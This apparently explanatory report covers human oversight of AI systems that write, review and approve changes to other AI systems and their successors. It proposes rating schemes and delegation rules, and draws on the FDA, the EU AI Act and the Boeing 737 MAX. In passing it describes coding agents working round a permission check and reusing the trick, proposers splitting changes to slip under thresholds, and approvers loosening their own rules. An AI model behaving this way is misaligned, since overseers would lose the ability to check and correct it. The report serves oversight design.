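# Keeping human oversight when AI systems approve their successors or changes to other AI systems

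## How changes to AI systems are approved today

Approval is the step in AI development where a person or a machine decides whether a change to an AI system may take effect. In this report, a change is any modification to an AI system or to what produces it: its code, training data, training recipe (the settings and steps by which a model learns), weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model), tools, permissions or tests. Software companies have long had engineers review each other's code before adding it to the product, and AI laboratories adopted the practice. Until recently, people both wrote and reviewed the code. At some of the companies that build the most capable models, AI systems now write most of the code and also review part of it.

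An AI system that does this work is helping to make other AI systems, which may include its own successor. A successor is a model built wholly or partly by an earlier model and meant to replace it or take over its work. If each successor helps build a better one, the result is a loop called recursive self-improvement. Mint reported in September 2026 that some companies use the term for any feedback from AI into model development, while others use it only for a loop that runs with no people in it. Engineers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. This counts as recursive self-improvement under the broader definition but not the stricter one, because people still approve the results.

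### One change, from proposal to release

Suppose an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) finds many near-identical web pages in a laboratory's training data and writes a short program to filter them out. The filter has to pass several gates, which are points in development where a change needs approval to continue, before it affects anyone outside the company. Laboratories differ in how many gates they have and what they call them. Outsiders learn about automated research mostly from company disclosures, which *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes as "patchy, voluntary releases". The sequence below is therefore simplified.

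At the proposal stage, somebody decides that the filter is worth pursuing. Little is at stake yet, and models already make some of these choices. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its model Claude, staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked several Claude models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. People still seem to add something at this stage, though this evidence depends on Claude's judgment.

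Code review comes next. Reviewers decide whether the filter does what its description claims, without bugs or security holes, and if they approve it, it can be merged into the shared codebase. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The engineers who wrote the code had missed all of those bugs, so the result shows what an extra reader adds, but not how well the automated reviewer would do alone. Nobody at this stage decides whether a model trained on the filtered data will be better or safer.

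The team answers that question with an experiment. It trains small models with and without the filter, compares them, and decides whether to use the filter when training a large model. A change that works at small scale may not work at large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

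Whoever authorises the large training run commits a great deal of computing power to a whole recipe, in which the filter may be one entry among hundreds. This is the last point at which the company can easily drop the filter. Once training ends, the filter has shaped the model's weights, and deleting the program no longer removes its effects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that repairing a flaw in a trained model requires retraining, and that the developer may never detect the flaw.

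The finished model then goes into internal deployment, meaning use inside the company that built it, often before any public release. Somebody decides which staff and agents may use it, and with what tools and permissions. Outsiders see little of this step, even though it is when the new model can start writing and reviewing code for its own successor. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both used inside their companies before public deployment, a period not covered by rules that apply only from public deployment. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the government institutes in the United States and Britain had the same gap in 2025, because they assessed models only before external deployment.

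When the company releases a model publicly, it decides who outside the company may use it and under what safeguards. It can later switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

### Proposing, testing, recommending and authorising

The word "approval" often covers four different acts. The proposer, a person or an AI system, puts a change forward. A tester produces results, for example that the filter ran without errors or that the small model scored two points higher. A recommender weighs those results and advises for or against the change. The approver is the person or system whose decision lets the change take effect. In the example, the agent proposes the change, a suite of programs and small training runs tests it, the automated reviewer makes a recommendation, and an engineer approves the merge by pressing a button.

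A company can hand the first three acts to machines without reducing the engineer's authority. It can also hand over the fourth, authorisation, by setting its systems to merge any change in which the reviewer finds no defect. The reviewer then becomes an automated approver, meaning an AI system whose decision lets a change take effect without a person deciding that case. There is nothing inherently improper about this delegation, which means giving an approver authority over a stated class of changes while someone else stays answerable for the results.

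Authority can also shift to the reviewer without any change in settings. For example, the engineer might receive sixty changes a day. Reading each one carefully would take twenty minutes, or twenty hours in all, so she spends two minutes on each instead. She reads the reviewer's summary, approves the change if the summary lists no serious defects, and sends it back if the reviewer objects. After twenty working days, she has decided 1,200 cases and matched the reviewer's verdict every time. The record shows 1,200 human decisions, but the company's codebase would be the same if a line of code had copied the reviewer's verdicts.

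The engineer's agreement with the AI reviewer does not prove that she has stopped deciding, since a careful engineer with an excellent reviewer would also agree with it nearly always. She is still deciding if she would have stopped a bad change that the reviewer passed, but we cannot tell that from her ordinary record. The pressure on her is real. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says that he barely looks at raw code anymore. The problem with her position is that the reviewer is in effect making decisions that nobody chose to delegate to it. No one has said which changes it may decide or tested whether it can decide them, and her colleagues still believe that a person checks.

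### How much of the work AI systems do now

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. They are the company's own, about a product that it sells.

By Anthropic's count, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The count covers lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its stock-market listing, puts Claude's share of contributions to the company's codebase in September at more than 90%. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define "contribution" or state how much of the code reaches production without human retouching. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that no third party has verified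 several of its operating metrics. The two percentages are not directly comparable, and some of the apparent rise may come from differences in counting, because Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more before the summer on a count that included scripts and experimental code.

For people who approve changes, the volume of code matters more than the share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the filing that the average daily volume per engineer in the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times that of 2024. Again, the measures may differ, and lines of code are a poor measure of quality. But an engineer who spent as many hours reading code as in 2024 could give each line only about a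 forty-fifth of the time. Engineers who no longer type code have more hours for reading, but far fewer than 45 times as many. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

Research is further from full automation. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work is at or above the level where AI collaborates with people. "Leads" is AL4, which means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a "human supervises, course-corrects,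 and approves outputs", in the wording quoted by Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic places none of its measured work at AL5, where the system would find the problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

So the top two levels differ mainly in whether a person still directs and authorises. As Bodkin and colleagues observe, the definition of "leads" does not require that person to understand what they approve. The engineer with sixty changes a day would count as a human who approves outputs.

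OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, with figures up to October 2026, gives a more uneven picture. It estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. They succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 35% of tasks in launching them. Launching here means the engineering work, so even a higher score would not show who decides that a run should go ahead. The pace of development leaves little time to settle that question. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the nonprofit METR finds Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as a year ago.

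### Changes to itself, to a successor and to other systems

What an automated approver can safely decide depends on how the system under change relates to it.

A system may approve changes to itself. For example, the code reviewer might receive a change to its own instructions that would make it ignore a type of warning engineers find tiresome. If its judgement is flawed, that same flaw may keep it from seeing what is wrong with the change. Once it approves the change, it applies a looser standard to everything it reviews afterwards, including later changes to itself.

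When an AI system approves its successor, it judges a different model, but one that it may have helped to build and that may be more capable than it is. The two may also share training data and methods, and so be prone to correlated errors, which two reviewers tend to make on the same cases, making the second review less useful than it seems. The successor then becomes the approver. Anthropic describes a bad outcome in which the rare cases of misalignment in today's models (behaviour at odds with what the developers intended) compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Some companies say openly that they are moving towards having models build their successors. Mint quotes Elon Musk as saying of xAI's Grok models in March 2026 that "every successive model is built by the one before it", though he added that the process was not yet fully automated.

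Changes to unrelated systems are the easiest case. If Claude approves a bad change to a hospital's appointment software, patients may suffer, but the mistake does not alter Claude or its successor, and the hospital can look for it with ordinary quality control. However, if the same model wrote the change, it may overlook the same problems in review that it overlooked while writing.

These cases are harder to separate than they look. The filter for duplicate web pages came to code review as two hundred lines of routine data handling, unrelated to any particular model, but some months later it had shaped everything the next model learned. A company that classifies changes by the file they touch will misclassify the filter, so it has to check where each change ends up being used.

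### The red line of 2024

The best-known attempt to state a rule for approving such changes came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. After meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants published the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Under its first red line, an AI system needs "explicit human approval and assistance" before it can copy or improve itself, and the same goes for creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". The rule therefore covers self-approval and most successors. The rule is not binding on companies, but a later IDAIS text, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, asks developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

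The signatories left almost every term in the rule undefined. "Approval" could mean a decision on each change or one standing permission for thousands of changes. It could come at any gate from code review to release, from a person who has studied the evidence or one who has read a summary. A year later, Clymer and colleagues still found the criteria for meaningful human approval unclear, and Bodkin and colleagues hold that approval without comprehension is meaningless. The rule also requires "assistance", which pressing the start button might satisfy. "Improve" could cover every bug fix to the training code or only a new model. The phrase "similar or greater abilities" does not cover a small, weak model that reviews a strong one's work, though a fault in the reviewer could let many problems through. In their abstract, Clymer and colleagues widen the rule considerably by restating it to cover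 improving "other AI systems" too.

In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one respondent warned that the more concrete a red line for automated research becomes, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk" that worries people. That is a fair objection to using any single number or test to measure danger, but it is less helpful to an engineer who needs to know what she must do before a change goes ahead.

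Anthropic's practice seems to comply with the current wording, because the level is defined so that a human supervises every task Claude leads and approves the output. Whether that is enough depends on what those people can check and what happens when one of them refuses approval. It remains to be settled which decisions a person must make, which a machine may make on a person's behalf, and what conditions each approval step must meet so that people can still review, refuse and reverse a change, even when the change is the next model.

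## Deciding which approvals stay with people and which may be delegated

If an engineer has no time to read the sixty changes she is asked to sign each day, her company does better to decide in advance which changes need her judgement and openly delegate the rest to an automated approver. To do this, it needs a way to sort changes and rules for whoever receives the authority to approve them.

### Sorting changes

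Four properties of a change matter most. Consequence is the worst result an informed sceptic would find plausible if the change turned out to be wrong. Reversibility is whether the company could get back to where it was, and how long that would take. Reach is how many later systems inherit the change. Novelty is how little the company knows about the ways changes of this kind fail, because it has made few of them or never followed them up.

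The reach and reversibility of a change need more weight here than in ordinary software. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps nothing, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again. A model trained on that later work may pick up the habit, which would then remain in the model even if the saved skill were deleted. Gong and colleagues want safeguards to grow with an update's scope, persistence and potential to spread.

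A simple procedure can sort the changes. Someone first finds out where the change will end up, then checks whether it alters the approval process: the approver's instructions, its tests, the list of things it may decide, or the log of its decisions. People decide on any such change, however small. Every other change is rated from 0 (harmless) to 3 (grave) on each of the four properties, and the highest rating determines who decides. If it is 0 or 1, an automated approver may decide. If it is 2, the decision goes to a person who knows the area. If it is 3, the decision goes to a senior person and a colleague from outside the team, either of whom can refuse the change.

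Averaging the ratings would be a mistake. Suppose an agent asks for permission to delete old backups. No other system would inherit the change, and the company has granted such permissions before, so reach and novelty both score 0. Consequence and reversibility both score 3, because one error could destroy the only copy of a model. The average is 1.5, which would put the request between approval by a machine and approval by a single engineer.

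The table applies the procedure to eight changes. The ratings are illustrative, and another company could reasonably choose others.

| Change | Consequence | Reversibility | Reach | Novelty | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix in a plotting script | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Automated approver |
| Filter for near-identical web pages, for experiments only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Automated approver |
| The same filter, for the next large model's data | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | One person |
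| Repair method that a coding agent saves for reuse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | One person |
| Permission for an agent to delete old backups | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Senior person and outside colleague |
| New training recipe | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Senior person and outside colleague |
| Edit to the safety tests | Not rated: alters the approval process | | | | Senior person and outside colleague |
| Start of a successor's training run | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Senior person and outside colleague |

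Even for the plotting script, the score depends on how the team uses it. An error does little harm if the script only draws a usage chart for a weekly meeting. But if the team also relies on its curves to decide whether to continue a training run, a wrong axis could hide a failing run, and the fix should get a 2.

The web-page filter appears twice because its effects depend on whether it can reach large training runs. If it selects data only for small models that the team throws away, a mistake means repeating an experiment, but in a large model's data it means retraining the model, if anyone notices. The team might not notice if, for example, the filter removed most of the pages in a small language that none of them reads, because websites in that language copy a lot of text from one another. A company can save a good deal of human attention by putting a technical barrier between experimental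 code and large training runs, letting the automated approver decide on the experimental side and having a person decide what crosses.

The backup permission shows why reversibility has to cover effects as well as settings. The company can withdraw the permission in seconds, but that will not restore the lost backups.

Even a routine-looking edit to the safety tests can affect many models. Suppose someone removes forty questions as out of date. If the removal is wrong, restoring the questions is easy, but every model that passed the shortened test in the meantime needs retesting. Gong and colleagues likewise distinguish between keeping one unsafe skill, which affects later tasks, and loosening the procedure that admits skills, which can affect many later updates.

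The decision to start a successor's training run has a high rating mostly because of its reach, since the finished model may review the code for the model after it. Starting the run causes no immediate harm, and the company can still stop it or delete the weights, but refusal gets harder once the company has paid for the run and promised the product. An article on AI governance in the National Law Review suggests that firms require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor, which would leave this decision to people whatever its ratings.

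Whoever proposes a change should not be the only one to rate it. If an agent labels its own change "routine", somebody needs to check that label, and a change without a rating should go to a person by default. The company can also have someone re-rate a random sample of the changes that its automated approver decided. When people disagree about whether a change deserves a 1 or a 2, the higher rating is safer, because their disagreement is a sign that the company does not know this kind of change well.

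One objection is that people will still have too much to review. If the procedure sends 54 of the engineer's 60 changes to the automated approver, the remaining 6 take her two hours at twenty minutes each. If it sends only 30, she has ten hours of reading and will start to skim again. The company can then narrow the reach of more changes, hire reviewers or slow the rate of proposals. It will also be tempted to lower the ratings until the work fits the staff, which would make the ratings meaningless.

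### Rules for delegated authority

Delegation needs rules because an approver with vague authority tends to acquire more of it. The six rules below would also apply to a human deputy, though some of the reasons for them are specific to AI.

The proposer and the approver must be separate. A system that proposes a change has already judged it good, so asking it to approve the change adds little. Gong and colleagues would separate the authority to approve lasting updates from the ability to propose them, and enforce this with restricted permissions and outside control over what gets committed. In practice, the account that writes the code cannot merge it. A second copy of the same model technically meets this rule, but Gong and colleagues warn that a different verifier is not independent if it has the same blind spots. A company can reduce the overlap by using a reviewer from another developer,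 withholding the proposer's explanation until the reviewer has read the code, and running tests that the proposer has never seen.

Gong and colleagues write that testing a change before admitting it, or "gating", "provides evidence for an admission decision but does not itself authorize deployment". They give the example of two candidate updates, one of which leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and the other 30%. Choosing between them at random gives an average rate of 20%, but if the riskier update also completes more tasks, a process that always picks the better task score raises the rate to 30%. The selection makes the system more dangerous even though the test measures task success correctly. Someone therefore has to weigh test results against whatever the tests leave out. For a delegated class of changes, a person does this in advance by deciding that certain tests are enough for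 that class. The authority comes from that person's decision, which they have to revisit when the tests no longer fit the changes.

An approver cannot change its own instructions, tests or scope. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for robots that improve their own way of learning. It places a verifier inside the improvement loop to decide which updates to keep, and an evaluator outside that the loop cannot read, train on or modify. Only the evaluator may judge a revision of the verifier, because a verifier that judged its own revisions could learn to satisfy its own standard without becoming better. Zhou and colleagues add that a revised verifier is not better merely because it accepts more updates.

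An AI code reviewer can suggest an edit to its own instructions, but a person decides whether to accept it after running the old and new versions on the same past changes, with known outcomes, and comparing how often each errs. A person should also decide which changes the AI may approve, since an AI that can redefine "routine" can in effect approve anything. A written rule is not enough if the AI's account can edit its instruction file, so the company has to store that file where the AI cannot change it.

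An AI system with authority to approve changes may not pass that authority to another system. For example, an automated approver might split the reading of a four-thousand-line change among five subordinate agents. They may read and report, but if one agent's verdict counts as approval, a system that nobody has tested is making the decision. The same rule applies when the company replaces the model behind its approver with a newer one. The newer model may be better at almost everything, but it should still start with no authority because nobody has yet measured it in this job. Without this rule, the power to approve would pass from each model to its successor by default, without any person deciding that it should.

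Delegated authority expires on a set date, or earlier if the approver, the proposers or the type of change alters. An approver that did well on code written by people may later do worse on code written by agents. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about risk estimates in general. A bound on the danger of each round of updates has to remain valid as the system adapts, and estimates from an obsolete model cannot provide one. An expiry date also prevents a delegation from continuing indefinitely because everyone is too busy to review it. If nobody renews it, the decisions return to people. The queue then grows and somebody complains, which is inconvenient but shows the company that nobody has looked at the approver for months.

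Finally, a named person answers for the results. The National Law Review article bases this on financial regulation. Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves, must supervise the automated systems they use and name the people responsible for that supervision. When a trading algorithm malfunctions, the firm cannot escape liability by blaming the software. The article proposes that a company likewise appoint a senior person for each highly autonomous system, who has the authority to pause it and understands it well enough to know when to do so.

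Naming a person as responsible for an AI approver can make matters worse if that person has no power over it. The interdisciplinary framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, and so create an illusion of control. The named person must be able to narrow the approver's scope or switch it off without asking permission from the people whose deadline this would delay.

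She also needs a job that she can do. She cannot read ten thousand changes, but she can answer for the scope she chose, the test results she accepted and the samples she checked afterwards. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch performance over many cases and redesign the system. Delegation takes people out of real-time oversight, so the company needs to put more of their time into systemic oversight.

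### Approving a class of changes in advance

Every use of an automated approver depends on a person's earlier decision about a whole class of changes. This has advantages over approving changes one at a time. The person can think about the class once, with no one waiting for the merge, and has to write down what would count as a bad result. She also doesn't have to stay attentive through fifty separate reviews. But she has to foresee the changes that will arrive, and she loses the chance to notice something odd about a particular one.

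Medical device regulators have worked with this trade-off for several years. A company that makes AI software for reading scans may want to retrain it whenever new data arrive, but applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time would take longer than the retraining. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains that the manufacturer includes the plan in its first marketing application and may later make the changes that the FDA authorised with it. The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

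According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and assesses their impact. For software that looks for bleeding in head scans, the plan might allow retraining on images from two more makes of scanner. It would say where the new images come from, reserve some of them for testing and set a minimum share of bleeds that the retrained software must find. If the software falls short, the manufacturer cannot release the new version under the plan. Extending the software to look for tumours as well would fall outside the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also sets out when a modification still triggers a new submission. The guidance is not binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens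 points out, but the FDA decides whether to authorise each plan.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets out when a changed system should be treated as a new one. *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements), and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under *Recital 128*, a high-risk system modified in this way should count as new and undergo a new assessment. The recital exempts systems that keep learning in use if their changes were "pre-determined by the provider and assessed at the moment of the conformity assessment".

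Both regimes limit an advance approval to changes described and assessed beforehand. The FDA reviews the plan for those changes, while the AI Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems do their own conformity assessment. A laboratory that adopts advance approval should follow the FDA and have someone outside the proposing team approve the plan.

For the web-page filters, such a plan could let the automated approver merge filters that remove only near-identical pages, and no more than 1% of all pages. Before each merge, the approver would train a small model and check that its score does not fall by more than half a point in any language. The permission would cover only experiments and end after ten filters or three months, whichever comes first. A person would have to approve anything else.

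Nobody could write a comparable plan for a new training recipe. Software that checks scans for bleeding has one task, and specialists can establish the right answer for each scan. A general model has no fixed list of tasks, and the effects that matter most may be ones nobody thought to test. Novelty therefore limits what can be approved in advance, however well the plan is drafted. Known classes of change have a weakness too, because proposers learn where the boundary of a class lies and describe their changes to fit inside it.

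### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a well-documented case of delegated approval going wrong. US law has long allowed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to authorize manufacturers' employees to check on its behalf that designs meet safety rules. The agency cannot match the engineering staff of a company like Boeing, and for decades the arrangement coincided with a very good safety record.

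The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In a June 2020 timeline, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing had meanwhile added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system with a limited range of use, so the agency gave it no special attention.

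In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail roughly four times as far as before. The software could act on a single sensor's reading. The inspector general found that Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA detailing the change. FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and through disconnected groups, which made its implications hard to recognise.

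The people with delegated authority were also in a difficult position, because they acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them. In its final report of September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees in this role perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and that some of the employees representing the FAA knew this and did not report it to the agency. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people.

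Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids interference with their work. The agency must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates findings about critical design features. The FAA had also taken back a simpler task in November 2019, issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. It returned part of that task to Boeing only in September 2025, when the company and the agency began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

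Several of the rules above would have applied here. The regulator classified the change using the proposer's description, and nobody reclassified it when the change grew. The regulator also delegated more authority during the project, although the evidence for doing so came from earlier, more familiar aircraft. A company runs the same risk if it lets its agents classify their own changes and classifies each change only once.

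The AI case differs from Boeing's in several ways, most of which make it harder. The FAA was a public body outside Boeing, with the power to ground the fleet. A laboratory that delegates to an automated reviewer usually owns both the reviewer and the product and sets the deadline, so no outside body granted the authority or can withdraw it. Boeing's engineers could disagree with one another and testify afterwards, whereas a thousand copies of one reviewer are likely to miss the same fault. An AI reviewer may also be approving its own next version, while approving MCAS did not change the engineers who approved it. Aviation had decades of agreed standards for checking designs, and AI developers have few. Automated reviewers do have some advantages. They have no salary or promotion at stake, although their training may have taught them to please whoever submits the work. A company can also run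 a reviewer a thousand times on old cases to see what it misses, which the FAA could never do with an engineer.

### Small changes that add up

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate it first issued in 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft instead of piece by piece. AI systems need this kind of whole-system review more often, because they go through as many changes in a few weeks as an aircraft does in years.

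Suppose an approver compares each new version of a model with the previous one and accepts a drop of 0.3 points on a safety test, because random variation between runs is larger than that. Forty such drops would lower the score by 12 points, even though every approval followed the rule. This can happen without anyone intending it, but a proposer who understands the threshold could also split one large change into forty small ones.

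The remedy is to compare the total with a fixed baseline. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of an update as the risk after it minus the risk before it, with the same evaluator and the same test conditions on both sides. If R₀ is the risk of the version that the company froze in January and R₄₀ the risk after forty updates, the separate effects add up as

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₄₀ − R₃₉) = R₄₀ − R₀.

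Comparing today's model directly with January's measures the total effect of all the changes made in between. This is also more reliable than testing each change separately. When scores vary randomly by about one point, a tester cannot detect a drop of 0.3 points but will almost certainly notice a drop of 12.

The risk of rare disasters adds up in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues note that if a company can bound the chance that each change causes serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm across all the changes is at most the sum of those bounds. Two hundred changes, each with a limit of 0.1%, therefore allow a total risk of up to 20%. The limit for a class should cover the number of changes as well as the size of each, which is why the plan for the web-page filters stops after ten.

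Changes that are safe individually can be dangerous together. For example, if one change lets an agent read customers' files and another lets it post to outside websites, the agent could leak those files. Gong and colleagues list as an open problem that safety properties testers have verified for single updates may not hold when memories, tools, permissions and evaluators all change together. Only a test of the combined system could find such a fault. The FDA goes some way towards this in its guidance by asking manufacturers to compare the device after each modification with the unmodified device, and to consider the collective impact of all the planned changes.

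Deciding what to compare is harder for a general-purpose model. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, discusses two ways of deciding when a modified general-purpose model has become a new one. The first is to measure behaviour directly, through a profile of capabilities or the answers to individual questions. Individual answers can reveal changes that a total score hides, since two versions may both get 90% right but fail on different questions. The second is to use a proxy based on how the model was modified. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use the computing power a modification takes, and set the threshold at a third of what the original training took. A proxy takes little effort to measure, but if regulators apply this one to each modification separately, ten modifications that each take a tenth of the original computing power will all stay below the threshold.

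The baseline needs protection too. If proposers can see the baseline test results after every change, they will gradually fit their changes to those tests, so the company should run the tests rarely and keep the questions hidden from the systems that propose changes. Fixed tests also go out of date as new kinds of failure appear. Zhou and colleagues suggest either rerunning earlier versions on the extended tests or keeping a subset of the tests unchanged throughout the comparison. People should decide whether to move the baseline, because an AI approver that reset it to last week's model would remove all earlier changes from the comparison.

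It makes sense to do the full comparison before a successor's training run, when the company can still leave changes out. Sometimes the combined changes will fail even though each one passed. The team can then remove half of them, test again and narrow the search, but it may find that no single change is to blame. Whoever would have had to approve a single change as large as the combined one must then decide whether to accept it.

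## Making human approval more than a signature

A company may require approval from a senior person and an outside colleague before it uses a new training recipe or starts training a successor. Their signatures add little safety if neither understands the recipe, or if the training run will start whatever they decide.

### What an approval needs in order to count

Clymer and colleagues drew up their recommendations after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They begin by asking developers to thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and how they conclude that those systems are safe. This covers the training process, the design of safeguards and the experiments that measure risk. Developers should "not only know the facts" of how they build their models but fully understand them.

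For example, an approver might know that the filter for near-identical web pages removes 8% of pages and that the small test model scored two points higher. Understanding the filter also requires knowing what kinds of pages make up the 8% and why removing them should raise the score. Only an approver with that understanding is likely to notice that most of the removed pages come from one small language.

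Clymer and colleagues want this understanding in place by the time AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". They define that as the point when the developer would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. They intend the threshold as an aid to discussion, not as a trigger for action. A company where AI writes most of the code may already be close to it.

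Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. They also say that an organisation has to provide time, resources and clear responsibilities, among other things. Together, the two papers imply that an approval counts if the approver understands the change, has adequate evidence about it, has time to consider it, is free to refuse, and can affect what happens next.

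Evidence is adequate if it includes material the proposer did not select. For the filter, this might be a random sample of the removed pages, the scores in each language and the results of any failed runs. Clymer and colleagues add that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. An AI critique can still help a human reviewer find faults if she can check it against the original results.

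The time an approver needs depends on the change, so a company cannot set her deadline from the release calendar alone. How free she is to refuse depends on what she would lose by refusing, including the goodwill of colleagues whose work she delays. Her decision has no effect if the training run has started before the request reaches her, or if the team can take the same request to someone more likely to approve it.

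A company cannot make up for one missing condition with more of another. An expert with all the evidence but only four minutes to read it is in much the same position as a novice with a week. At each gate, the company can usefully ask when somebody last refused a change and what happened afterwards. If nobody has refused one for a year, the proposals may have been excellent, but the company should find out whether its approvers feel able to say no.

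### What happens to review when volume grows

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that governance frameworks specify what overseers must be able to do but do little to address whether anyone could do it at every decision. Time is usually the first thing overseers lack, and there are now good data on how this happens in an ordinary software company.

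He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (proposed bundles of changes to the shared codebase) within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and checked for wider trends by looking at colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

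The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, its label for AI-written work appeared on about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
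| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve without comment after reading carefully and finding no problems, but the code they reviewed is unlikely to have become so much cleaner just as their workload doubled.

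Waiting times followed a similar pattern. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of the changes that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered faster because more changes received no human comment.

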